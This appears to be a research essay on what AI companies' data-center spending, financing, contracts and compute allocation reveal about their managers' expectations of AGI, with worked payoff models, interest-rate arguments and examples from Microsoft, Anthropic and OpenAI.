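Most AI data centers can serve more than one purpose. In early 2026 Microsoft assigned its scarce AI chips first to its own products, then to its researchers and then to Azure customers, according to The Decoder. Meta doesn't rent out cloud capacity, but *Die 730-Milliarden-Dollar-Schlacht* points out that it could sell computing power it doesn't need. The next table gives invented payoffs, in billions of dollars, for a company choosing what to build.

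| | No AGI | Late AGI | Early AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build nothing | 0 | −10 | −60 |
| General-purpose data center | 20 | 30 | 120 |
| Site suited only to giant training runs | −50 | −20 | 110 |

The general-purpose data center has the highest payoff in every column, so an executive should build it whether they expect AGI next year or are certain it will never arrive. An outsider who sees the company build it therefore learns nothing about when the company expects AGI.

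But this may be true only of the first such data center, which serves the customers who will pay most. A second one might lose $30 billion without AGI and gain $90 billion if AGI came early. If we ignore late AGI for simplicity, the company should build the second one only if it puts the chance of early AGI above 30/120, or 25%. As a company builds more, it eventually runs out of ordinary customers who will pay enough, and the data centers it builds after that are better evidence of what its managers believe about AGI.

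### Where ordinary demand runs out

Cahn's argument depends on spending having exceeded what cloud revenue growth can support, but that limit has risen since he wrote. In the year to September 2025, the three clouds' annualized revenue rose by about $63 billion, enough to support $155 to $230 billion of building. In the following year it rose by about $157 billion, enough for $390 to $580 billion. The three companies' 2026 capex exceeds its 2022 level by about $470 billion, which is about twice the most that the earlier growth could have supported but within the range for the later growth.

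In Wachter and Wachter's forecasts, the same companies' 2027 capex is about $670 billion above the 2022 level. To support that increase, they would need another $180 to $270 billion in yearly revenue, so their cloud businesses would have to grow by 41 to 62%. Those businesses grew by about 56% in the past year, and Amazon (2026) projects growth of more than 40% for AWS in both 2027 and 2028. The 2027 budgets are therefore close to the most that ordinary demand could justify, and they would exceed it if cloud growth slowed sharply.

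The limit is much lower if we don't count the labs as ordinary customers. By Jefferies' shares, OpenAI and Anthropic could have paid for as much as $30 billion of the three clouds' $110 billion of revenue in the third quarter. If all of that were new since 2025, growth from everyone else would support only about $90 to $130 billion of building. (The true figure is higher, because the labs were already large customers in 2025.)

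Whether to count the labs depends on where their money comes from. A bill of $30 billion a quarter, or $120 billion a year, roughly matches the $115 billion in combined annualized revenue that Jefferies cites for the two labs. The labs' customers could therefore be paying for most of this computing power, although the labs have other suppliers and other costs. The labs also use much of the computing power for research that they might cut if they stopped expecting better models.

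Two of Cahn's three examples look weaker now. Oracle has a backlog of about $664 billion and CoreWeave has one of $132.5 billion, so both are mostly building for customers who have signed contracts. If a belief in AGI motivates those contracts, it is more likely the customers' belief. Meta is his best example, because it has no cloud customers and Mark Zuckerberg talks openly about superintelligence. But Meta's revenue grew by 26% in the third quarter, helped by AI that improves its advertising.

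Cahn may well be right about the largest proposals. At the $10 to $15 billion per gigawatt per year that Dario Amodei quoted, 100 gigawatts would cost $1 to $1.5 trillion a year and 250 gigawatts would cost $2.5 to $3.75 trillion. A commenter on Cahn's essay argued that fairly modest AI could still justify a lot of spending. If it raised world output by 3% and cut wage costs by 1%, the gain would be nearly $4 trillion a year. If AI companies kept a third of that, they could pay for 100 gigawatts but not for 250. Anyone who paid for 250 gigawatts would have to expect much larger gains, but SemiAnalysis expects only 38 gigawatts in the United States in 2027.

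## Whether expecting transformative AI should raise or lower investment

Cahn's argument, like the broader inference from spending to timelines, depends on the assumption that expecting AGI gives a company a reason to build more. AGI could make data centers more valuable, but it could also lead a government to seize them or make money nearly worthless to their owners. A company that expected either outcome might build less.

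The conflict is sharpest for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) divides it into "aligned" AI, which makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year, and "unaligned" AI, which causes human extinction.

### Forces in both directions

Under Wachter and Wachter's rule, a company builds until its last dollar of capital earns the user cost, which is the required return plus depreciation. Transformative AI could change every part of this rule.

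| What the company expects | What changes in the rule | Desired capital |
|---|---|---|
| Computing earns more | Productivity rises | Rises |
| More of all income goes to capital, less to workers | Capital's share rises | Rises |
| The first to arrive keeps the customers | Capital earns an extra reward | Rises |
| Interest rates go up | Required return rises | Falls |
| Better chips replace today's sooner | Depreciation rises | Falls |
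| Rivals compete the profits away | Productivity, measured in dollars, rises less | Falls |
| Heavy taxes | The company keeps less of its income | Falls |
| Nationalization, a government-ordered halt or a catastrophe | A chance of losing everything | Falls |
| Money matters less afterwards | Later income is worth less to the owners | Falls |

For a given level of output, desired capital is proportional to capital's share of income. If that share rose from a third to a half, desired capital would rise by 50%. A tax that took a third of capital's income would cancel this increase, because the last dollar of capital would have to earn 60 cents a year before tax instead of 40.

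The effect of competition is harder to estimate. AI could make the world far richer while competition passed nearly all of the gain to customers through lower prices. A company that expected this could be very optimistic about AI and still see little reason to invest in it.

### A yearly chance of losing everything

Let h be the chance each year that the company loses its data centers and everything they would have earned. This works like extra depreciation, since an owner with a 15% chance of losing $100 loses $15 on average. The rule becomes

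$$\tfrac{1}{3}\left(\frac{z}{K}\right)^{2/3} = r+\delta+h \quad\Rightarrow\quad K = z\left(\frac{1/3}{r+\delta+h}\right)^{3/2}$$

If the required return rises from 15% to 20%, depreciation stays at 25% and h is 15%, the total goes from 40% to 20 + 25 + 15 = 60%, or 1.5 times as much. Desired capital is therefore multiplied by

$$1.5^{-3/2} \approx 0.54$$

It falls by about 46%, and productivity has to rise by a factor of about 1.8 (1.5 to the power 3/2) to restore it.

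| Change | Last dollar must earn | Desired capital | Productivity rise that offsets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required return up 5 points | 45 cents | −16% | 1.2-fold |
| 15% yearly chance of loss | 55 cents | −38% | 1.6-fold |
| Both | 60 cents | −46% | 1.8-fold |
| Both, and equipment loses 50% of its value a year | 85 cents | −68% | 3.1-fold |

(Adding h to the user cost treats the loss as equally likely at any moment. If it always came at the start of a year, before any income, desired capital would fall by 53%, and if it always came at the end, by 40%.)

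A 15% yearly chance of losing everything adds up to a 48% chance over the four-year life of a server. Even so, a 2.7-fold rise in productivity, the size Wachter and Wachter infer from the spending, would more than offset this risk and leave desired capital 46% higher than before.

If managers had begun to demand 60 cents instead of 40 when productivity jumped, an outsider would infer from the capital they are building that the jump was about 4.9-fold. So for a given budget, managers who fear losing their returns must be more optimistic about what AI will earn.

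### Who keeps the data centers

Transformative AI could bring the gain and the danger at once, though the calculation above treats them as separate. In the model, $1 of capital is worth $1.15 after an ordinary year, with 40 cents from income and 75 cents from the remaining equipment. If productivity jumps tenfold that year, the income rises to about $1.86 and the total to $2.61, but only if the company still owns the equipment and can use it. Expecting the jump is therefore a reason to build more only if the chance of keeping the equipment and its income is above 1.15/2.61, or 44%.

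| Productivity jump | What $1 of capital is worth afterwards, if the company keeps it | Chance of keeping it must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7-fold | $1.52 | 75% |
| Tenfold | $2.61 | 44% |
| Hundredfold | $9.37 | 12% |

The probability of the jump doesn't affect these thresholds. But if a manager thinks her company has only a 30% chance of keeping its data centers after a tenfold jump next year, she should build less the more likely she thinks the jump is.

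The thresholds also rise if money matters less to the owners after the jump. If a dollar is then worth half as much to them, they need an 88% chance of keeping the data centers after a tenfold jump, and even certainty of keeping them isn't enough after a 2.7-fold jump.

### Why interest rates might rise

Chow and colleagues' main claim is that expecting either kind of transformative AI should raise real interest rates, which are interest rates after subtracting inflation. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. With fewer savings available, borrowers have to pay more. The standard formula for this is the Ramsey rule:

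$$r = \rho + \sigma g$$

Here g is the growth rate, ρ is how much people discount the future, including for their chance of dying, and σ is how strongly they prefer to keep their spending steady over time. In the 2023 forum post that preceded the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish set σ to 1 and ρ to 1%. With those values, if people were certain that growth would rise from 2% to 30%, the real interest rate would rise from 3% to 31%. The American 30-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022, so the three concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or the markets were badly wrong.

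Interest rates react much less when people are unsure what will happen. If savers see a 50% chance that in 30 years they will be dead or so rich that an extra dollar won't matter, they will pay half as much for a bond that pays out then. Over 30 years, halving the price adds only about 2.3 percentage points to the bond's annual interest rate.

| Chance that a dollar won't matter by the time the bond pays | Rise in the 10-year rate | Rise in the 30-year rate |
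|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 2.9 points | 1.0 point |
| 50% | 7.2 points | 2.3 points |

Low rates are therefore good evidence that savers don't confidently expect transformative AI within ten years, but much weaker evidence against a moderate chance of it within thirty years.

Some evidence supports the mechanism. Chow and colleagues found that countries with higher real rates on inflation-linked bonds tended to grow faster over the following 10 to 20 years, though those observations overlap and other things changed too. For the link with death, they cite studies of individuals, including evidence that people in Malawi saved more and spent more on education when a new AIDS treatment lengthened lives.

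Higher rates can also cancel out the gain from faster growth. If a company's dividends grow with the economy, its shares are worth next year's dividend divided by (r − g). With ρ at 3% and growth rising from 2% to 4%, the share price falls from 20 to 14 times the dividend if σ is 2, stays at 33 times if σ is 1, and rises from 50 to 100 times if σ is 0.5. This is one reason Chow and colleagues think share prices are a poor guide to AI timelines.

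### Whether investors can profit

Critics reply that nobody can get rich by betting that transformative AI will arrive, because the winnings would come when the investor is dead or no longer needs them. An asset that paid $100 the day after it arrived would be worthless to its holder by then, so nobody should pay for it beforehand. A well-informed investor would instead spend more now, but tens of millions of savers would have to do the same before world interest rates rose. On this view, long-term rates reflect the expectations of ordinary savers, most of whom know little about AI.

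The reply is right that a few experts can't raise rates by spending their savings, but it goes too far in ruling out profit. If the 30-year real rate rose from 2.75% to 5.75%, a bond paying a lump sum in 30 years would lose 58% of its value. An investor who had bet against the bond would profit at once, as long as other savers changed their minds while money still mattered. She could also borrow cheaply and spend the money today, as Chow and colleagues suggest, though lenders would limit how much she could borrow. Many investors who expect transformative AI to arrive soon buy shares in AI companies, which makes sense if they think property rights will survive.

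If the reply is correct, it also undermines the inference from corporate spending. Company owners who expected to be dead or indifferent to money within five years would gain nothing from a data center that paid off in six. Owners who build one show that they expect ownership to keep mattering.

### What bond markets did

In the July 2026 version of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or xAI released models. Yields on long-term American government bonds fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. If good news about AI raised growth expectations in the way Chow and colleagues describe, yields should have risen.

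If the labs' release dates were random within each year, a fall this large within 15 trading days of a release would happen by chance about 4% of the time. Over 30 trading days the figure is 13%, which is not convincing. The result is stronger for the 17 releases around which Metaculus forecasters moved their median date for general AI earlier, with figures of 0.7% and 4%. The other 13 releases had no reliable effect.

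In September 2025, Andrews and Farboodi took the falls to mean that investors expected slower growth in consumption or a lower chance of an extreme outcome. The later version of their paper gives more weight to other explanations. AI's gains might go mainly to shareholders, while the people who set bond prices fear for their wages and want safe savings. Rich households might save most of their gains. Faster growth might also make government debt safer, although the price of insurance against an American default hardly moved.

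The pattern may also depend on which models are included. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added models whose weights anyone can download, for a total of 47 models. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around closed releases and rose by about 0.1 points around open ones, so the overall effect was roughly zero. He also found no meaningful difference between releases that brought forecast dates forward and those that pushed them back, which conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's main result. Both studies cover too few releases to settle the matter, but they make it hard to treat bond yields as a simple gauge of AGI expectations.

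Long-term real rates have risen since 2022. In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026), Halperin put the American 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within historical norms. Wachter and Wachter give 2.7% for May. If AI caused the whole increase since the end of 2022, that would imply about a 28% chance that a dollar won't matter in 30 years. Halperin thinks the rise since the pandemic probably has more to do with monetary policy. He also thinks AI companies' own borrowing is probably pushing rates up, which could happen even if nobody expected transformative AI.

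### The rate a builder pays

A company that builds data centers pays more than the government's rate because investors want extra return for taking risk, and that extra return can rise even when government yields fall. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11%, the risk-free rate falls to near zero, and the equity premium, the extra return investors demand on shares, rises from 6% to over 20%. The changes are smaller in Wachter and Wachter's model, where the risk-free rate rises by about half a point and the premium by about 3 points. If a builder's required return rose by the combined 3.5 points, its desired capital would fall by about 12%.

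This effect may be weaker for AI companies. A worker who fears losing her job to AI might accept a low return on AI shares because they would pay off just when she needed the money.

These rates depend on what investors in general expect, so one company's private forecast doesn't change them much. A company that expects transformative AI sooner than the market does can still borrow at ordinary rates, so interest costs give it little added reason to hold back. In the earlier calculation, it would face only the 15% chance of loss, and its desired capital would fall by 38% instead of 46%.

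### Owners who want more than profit

Investors may also want to own computing power when transformative AI arrives, whatever it earns before then. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which each household's wealth when transformative AI is invented determines how much AI labor it will control. Households therefore compete to accumulate wealth, and they accept lower returns from productive capital in exchange for a larger share of that labor later. Interest rates rise well before the technology exists, but in this model expecting transformative AI encourages investment.

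A founder may care more about influence than wealth. Suppose $50 billion of extra computing power would return only $40 billion on average, so a company seeking profit would not invest. The founder thinks it would raise her lab's chance of building transformative AI first by 5 percentage points. She would give up $300 billion of the company's value to be certain of coming first, because she believes she would handle the technology more safely than her rivals. The 5 points are therefore worth $15 billion to her, which is more than the $10 billion loss, so she invests.

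Her decision shows that she takes transformative AI seriously, but it also depends on how much she trusts herself and distrusts her rivals. The decision would make sense only if she controlled the company or had investors who shared her aims. Another founder with the same concern might turn down a profitable data center if he thought a faster race made a catastrophe more likely.

### How long the asset lasts

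Transformative AI affects an investment directly only if it arrives while the asset is still earning income. The table shows the share of an asset's present value that comes from income after the arrival date, assuming constant income and a 10% discount rate.

| Asset | AI arrives in 2 years | In 5 years | In 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers that last 4 years | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| Buildings that last 20 years | 80% | 55% | 11% |

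If transformative AI arrived in five years, a data center building bought today would be worth 55% more if the arrival doubled the income from data centers, and 55% less if it wiped that income out. The servers would be worth the same in either case, unless the company needed them to win the race to transformative AI or to keep its customers until then.

Expecting transformative AI should raise investment when it will arrive within the asset's life, customers will pay much more for computing, and the owners expect to keep the income and still value it. A company that expects this before bond investors do has an even stronger reason to build. The expectation should lower investment when the owners think they will probably lose the asset, or when competition, taxes or higher required returns will reduce the asset's value by more than AI increases it.

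The effect can also differ between assets in the same data center. Suppose managers expect AI to double the income from both servers and buildings in two years, and a government to take over the industry three years after that. Four-year servers bought today are then worth 45% more than they would be without AI, while a 20-year building is worth about 31% less. The same forecast should lead these managers to buy more servers and put up fewer buildings.

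## Investment choices that would separate short from long timelines

Managers who expect AGI soon might buy more servers and fewer buildings without changing their total budget. How a company divides its spending, and the terms it accepts, may therefore reveal more about its timeline than the amount it spends.

Suppose two executives agree about ordinary demand for AI, but she expects AGI within three years and he expects it in twenty.

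### Chips and buildings

A company that expects AGI soon has a reason to favor chips, because they recover their cost quickly and it wants them running before AGI arrives. A company that expects AGI later can put more into buildings and power, since it expects to refill the same building with new chips several times before then. This predicted difference is weak, because chips need a building, and the company with short timelines may value the building even more than the other company does if it expects to keep the building after AGI.

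Microsoft's latest figures seem to show a shift toward chips. The dollar amounts for the two kinds of asset are calculated from rounded shares.

| | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capex | $41.0 billion | $45.2 billion |
| Share spent on short-lived assets | About two thirds | About three quarters |
| Short-lived assets, mainly processors | $27 billion | $34 billion |
| Long-lived assets, mainly data centers | $14 billion | $11 billion |

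The rise in the short-lived share of Microsoft's capex is probably weak evidence about AGI timelines. Microsoft's July accounting change took about $15 billion of leases out of its capex forecast for the rest of 2026, or roughly $7.5 billion a quarter. Adding back $5.6 billion of long-lived assets would return the short-lived share to two thirds. The short-lived figure also includes higher memory and storage costs. Some of the processors aren't for AI, since Microsoft told investors that customers were also using more ordinary computing.

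### Longer lives on paper

Companies spread the cost of a data center over its expected useful life and subtract a share, called depreciation, from profit each year. The shares are usually equal.

| $100 billion of | Assumed life | Yearly depreciation |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | 15 years | $6.7 billion |
| Buildings | 25 years | $4.0 billion |
| Servers | 4 years | $25.0 billion |
| Servers | 6 years | $16.7 billion |

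Microsoft lengthened the period over which it depreciates its data centers from 15 years to 25. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* (2026) reports the change. It raised reported yearly profit by about $2.7 billion for every $100 billion of new buildings, but it brought in no extra cash, and Microsoft will still record the full cost over the longer period.

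Depreciating a building over a longer period is weak evidence that a company expects 2050 to look much like today. The building can hold chips after AGI as well as before it, and managers under pressure from investors have a reason to choose the longest period they can defend. Shortening the depreciation period for servers from six years to four would be more credible evidence of a company's expectations, because it would lower reported profit. But the company might simply expect better chips rather than early AGI.

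### Selling capacity years ahead

A computing supplier that expects AGI soon should prefer short contracts or insist on the right to raise its price. Suppose capacity rents for $10 billion a year and AGI would triple the price. If the supplier signs an eight-year contract at today's price and AGI arrives after three years, it gives up $20 billion a year for the remaining five years, or $100 billion in total. A supplier that expects AGI only after the contract ends does not expect to give up any of this revenue.

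index.vn reports that in February 2026 OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to its existing $38 billion deal with Amazon's cloud business. Selling capacity that far ahead looks like the choice of a supplier with a long timeline. But Amazon also agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and its stake would probably gain value if AGI came early, which would make up for some of the rent it lost by committing the capacity in advance. Amazon may also have been unwilling to build the capacity without a long contract.

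Microsoft's signed commercial contracts had a value-weighted average length of 2.3 years in June 2026. Over the previous year, the amount due more than 12 months ahead grew by 112%, while the amount due sooner grew by 37%, so customers were committing further into the future. Much of the growth came from OpenAI, without which the total contract backlog grew by 25% instead of 84%.

It is less clear how short timelines would affect the contracts that buyers sign. A lab that expects AGI in three years might sign a ten-year contract just to secure the first three, or it might insist on the right to cancel early because it can't predict what it will need afterwards. Anthropic has signed both firm and cancellable contracts. A contract that bound the buyer until about 2029 and became easy to cancel after that would be stronger evidence of short timelines.

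### Paying for speed

If a data center opens a year late, an executive who expects AGI in three years loses a third of the time she thinks is left, while one who expects it in twenty years loses a twentieth. The first executive should pay more to avoid the delay. But if the data center would earn $3 billion a year from ordinary customers, opening it six months sooner is worth $1.5 billion in sales to either of them, so only paying more than that would suggest that AGI was the reason.

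Over its 2026 fiscal year, Microsoft cut the time between receiving new chips and putting them to work by nearly half in its largest regions. Any owner would want to do this, whatever its AGI timeline, because a $10 billion batch of chips that lasts five years loses about $5.5 million in value for each day it sits in a warehouse. To test whether the speedup reflects a belief about AGI, an outsider would need to know what Microsoft paid for it. Anthropic did pay extra for short-term capacity in 2026, but it had customers waiting, which could explain the premium.

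### Selling shares or borrowing

An executive who expects AGI soon should prefer borrowing to selling shares, and should borrow long-term at a fixed rate, especially if she thinks AGI will push interest rates up. Suppose investors value her company at $1 trillion and it needs $50 billion. If it sells new shares, the buyers get about 4.8% of the company. She expects AGI to make the company worth $5 trillion in three years, which would make that stake worth $238 billion. If the company borrowed at 6% instead, it would owe about $60 billion by then. An executive with longer timelines who expects the company to be worth $1.25 trillion would find the shares and the loan about equally expensive.

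Her preference assumes that the company survives if AGI is late. A company must repay its lenders on schedule either way, so the fear of bankruptcy that limited Dario Amodei's orders is also a reason to sell shares rather than borrow. Anthropic's $107.3 billion share sale is therefore only slight evidence against a short timeline. The sale does suggest that Anthropic's managers weren't certain of enormous profits within three years.

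The other companies' choices partly reflect how much cash they have. *Microsoft's profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending* (Martin, 2026) reports third-quarter free cash flow of $18.6 billion at Microsoft and minus $9.1 billion at Alphabet. CNA says that heavy AI investment has made Alphabet and Meta rely more on borrowing. Microsoft also returned more than $43 billion to shareholders in its 2026 fiscal year, through dividends and purchases of its own shares. An executive who expected AGI within three years would seem to have better uses for that money, although one who thought the shares were far too cheap would have a good reason to buy them.

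### Research or customers

A lab that expects AGI soon should keep more of its computing power for research, because a better model would be worth more to it than this year's sales. Anthropic spent at most 27% of its compute bill on serving customers in the first half of 2026, and in the second quarter it earned $2.08 for every dollar of its whole bill. Each dollar it spent on customers therefore brought in roughly $7.70. (An extra dollar would probably have earned less.)

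A lab with a long timeline could also favor research, because research produces next year's products. But a long timeline would explain that choice less well if the research share kept rising after sales growth had slowed and investors were asking for profits.

### Projects that pay after a decade

Suppose a power project costs $10 billion, earns nothing for ten years and then earns $4 billion a year for twenty years. At a 10% discount rate, that income is worth about $13.1 billion today, so an investor with long AGI timelines should approve the project. Suppose an investor with short timelines sees an even chance that AGI will have led to cheaper sources of power by the time the project starts earning, halving its income. She would value the income at about $9.8 billion and should turn the project down. If she instead expected AGI to make power scarcer, she would have more reason to invest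 than the investor with long timelines.

Microsoft's future leases don't extend as far ahead as this, but they have been extending further. In March 2026, the leases were due to begin between fiscal 2026 and 2031, according to Wachter and Wachter. By the end of June, the latest start was fiscal 2033, and some of the leases run for 20 years. An executive who was sure AGI would overturn the business by 2029 would have little reason to sign them, unless she expected AGI to run in the same data centers or couldn't get good sites on shorter terms.

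### The AGI clause

Ordinary demand can explain almost every choice so far, but it has less influence on a contract term that takes effect only if AGI arrives. Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI attracted so much attention because for years it included such a term, under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI.

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) shows that OpenAI and Microsoft had trouble settling what AGI meant. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A 2023 agreement reportedly defined it instead as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit for the earliest investors. In October 2025, OpenAI said that an independent panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI and that Microsoft would keep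 its rights to models and products through 2032, even after AGI. The companies dropped the AGI clause in April 2026.

In principle, the price of removing such a clause indicates how likely managers think early AGI is. If early AGI would cost Microsoft $30 billion in income under the clause, removing it is worth $15 billion to managers who put the chance at 50%, and $1.5 billion to managers who put it at 5%.

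Microsoft gave up its exclusive license and its exclusive right to host OpenAI's models, and stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue. In return, OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its own revenue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) puts that share at 20%.

Under the old terms, exclusivity would have ended with AGI, so it was worth little to Microsoft if its managers expected AGI in 2027 and much more if they expected it after 2032. OpenAI could expect to gain about a year of freedom from exclusivity if it thought AGI would arrive in 2027, and more than five years if it thought AGI would arrive after 2032. On timelines alone, the trade makes most sense if Microsoft expected AGI sooner than OpenAI did, which seems unlikely.

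There are simpler explanations. OpenAI wanted to sell through Amazon immediately, and its revenue chief had complained in a memo that the Microsoft partnership limited its reach among businesses. Microsoft wanted to avoid a dispute. Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried about a premature declaration (Fortune, 2025). "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty," a person familiar with Microsoft's position told The Irish Times. Managers could want that certainty even if they thought real AGI was decades away.

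### The choices side by side

| Choice | Expects AGI within three years | Expects AGI in twenty years | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips or buildings | More on chips | More on buildings and power | Chip prices and lease accounting |
| Selling capacity ahead | Short contracts, or a price that can rise | Long contracts at a fixed price | Shares in the customer |
| Paying for speed | More than the sales a delay would lose | No more than those sales | Customers already waiting |
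| Raising money | Long, fixed-rate borrowing | Shares, when their price is high | Fear of bankruptcy |
| Using compute | Research, even as sales growth slows | Customers, as sales growth slows | Research leads to new products |
| Projects that pay after a decade | Mostly declines | Accepts if the return is good | AGI could make them more valuable |
| Clauses triggered by AGI | Worth a lot | Worth almost nothing | Other terms in the same deal |

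### A worked example with three observations

Suppose an observer gives a 20% chance that a company's managers expect AGI within three years and an 80% chance that they expect it in twenty. She then sees the company spend heavily, sell shares to raise money, and pay for a right that is worth something only if an independent panel verifies AGI by 2029. The probabilities in the table are assumptions.

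| Observation | Chance if managers expect AGI within three years | Chance if they expect it in twenty | Likelihood ratio | Observer's estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy spending | 88% | 80% | 1.1 | 22% |
| Sale of shares | 40% | 50% | 0.8 | 18% |
| Purchase of the AGI-only right | 30% | 5% | 6 | 57% |

Her odds go from 0.25 to 1.32:

$$0.25 \times 1.1 \times 0.8 \times 6 = 1.32, \qquad \frac{1.32}{1+1.32} \approx 57\%$$

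Heavy spending raises her estimate by less than two percentage points, and the share sale lowers it by more than that. The purchase of the AGI-only right then roughly triples her estimate. Matching the effect of that purchase would take about 19 independent observations, each as weak as the heavy spending.

The result depends heavily on how often managers with long timelines would buy the right anyway, perhaps as cheap insurance. If they would do so 15% of the time instead of 5%, the ratio falls to 2 and she ends at 31%. If the company was offered the right and declined, she should go from 18% to 14%, because most managers with short timelines would have declined too. (Multiplying the ratios also assumes that the observations are independent once the managers' timeline is known. They wouldn't be if the company sold the shares to pay for the right.)

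### Differences and changes

Nobody knows these probabilities for real companies, but comparing companies and dates removes some of the guesswork. Suppose the share of compute that company i uses for research in year t is

$$y_{it} = a_i + m_t + b\,p_{it}$$

Here a is the company's usual habit, m covers conditions that affect every company that year, such as chip prices, p is its managers' probability of AGI within three years, and b is how strongly that probability affects the choice. The level y mixes all of these together. Subtracting company B's change over a period from company A's removes both a and m:

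$$\Delta y_A - \Delta y_B = b\,(\Delta p_A - \Delta p_B)$$

If company A's research share rises from 40% to 60% and company B's from 30% to 40%, shared conditions can account for only 10 points of A's 20-point increase. If A's executives had recently shortened their timeline and B's hadn't, that change of belief would be a good explanation for the other 10.

A new AGI forecast wouldn't be the only possible explanation for a change in company A's spending. Something else may have affected A alone, such as a late delivery from a supplier. An executive who has already decided to spend more may also announce an earlier date for AGI to justify the decision. Outsiders should therefore compare the date of the new forecast with the dates of the orders, not with the later spending.

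Anthropic's history is a rough test of this kind. In February 2026 Amodei told Patel that over the previous three years the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two. Over the same period, Anthropic's revenue grew from almost nothing to billions of dollars a year. Its compute bill for the second quarter of 2026 was larger than its revenue for all of 2025. If Amodei's timeline hardly moved while spending multiplied, most of the increase must have had another cause, and revenue is the obvious candidate.

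### What companies could disclose

For comparisons between companies to work, they would have to count the same things. Wachter and Wachter found that Microsoft includes finance leases in its capex, Meta adds its repayments on such leases, and the other three report only cash spending. Oracle leaves out chips that its customers supply. Hyperscalers' payments to neoclouds such as CoreWeave generally count as running costs, so a company that rents chips seems to spend less of its budget on them than one that buys them. (Microsoft evidently counts some rented chips as capex, since late deliveries under contracts to rent AI chips lowered its October forecast, according to Mint.)

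A useful company spending report would separate chips, buildings and power, treat leases the same way, and show how much of any increase came from higher prices. It would list commitments by year, the cost of canceling each, and what the company paid for faster delivery. It would also disclose any contract term that depends on AGI and how the contract defines AGI.

The split of compute between research and customers may be the easiest of these to obtain. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) recommends that companies track it to show how far AI has taken over AI research, and that they also track how much research spending goes to capital. Because the figures are commercially sensitive, the paper suggests that companies could report them confidentially to governments, perhaps for publication as industry totals. These totals would be much less useful for inferring timelines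 because they would hide the differences between companies.

The most direct evidence would be the probabilities of AGI by various dates that managers used when they approved a budget. A company could give its dated planning documents to an auditor, who would publish them five years later, when they had lost most of their commercial value. Managers who knew their plans would be published might write them with future readers in mind, so plans written before the arrangement began would be the most trustworthy.
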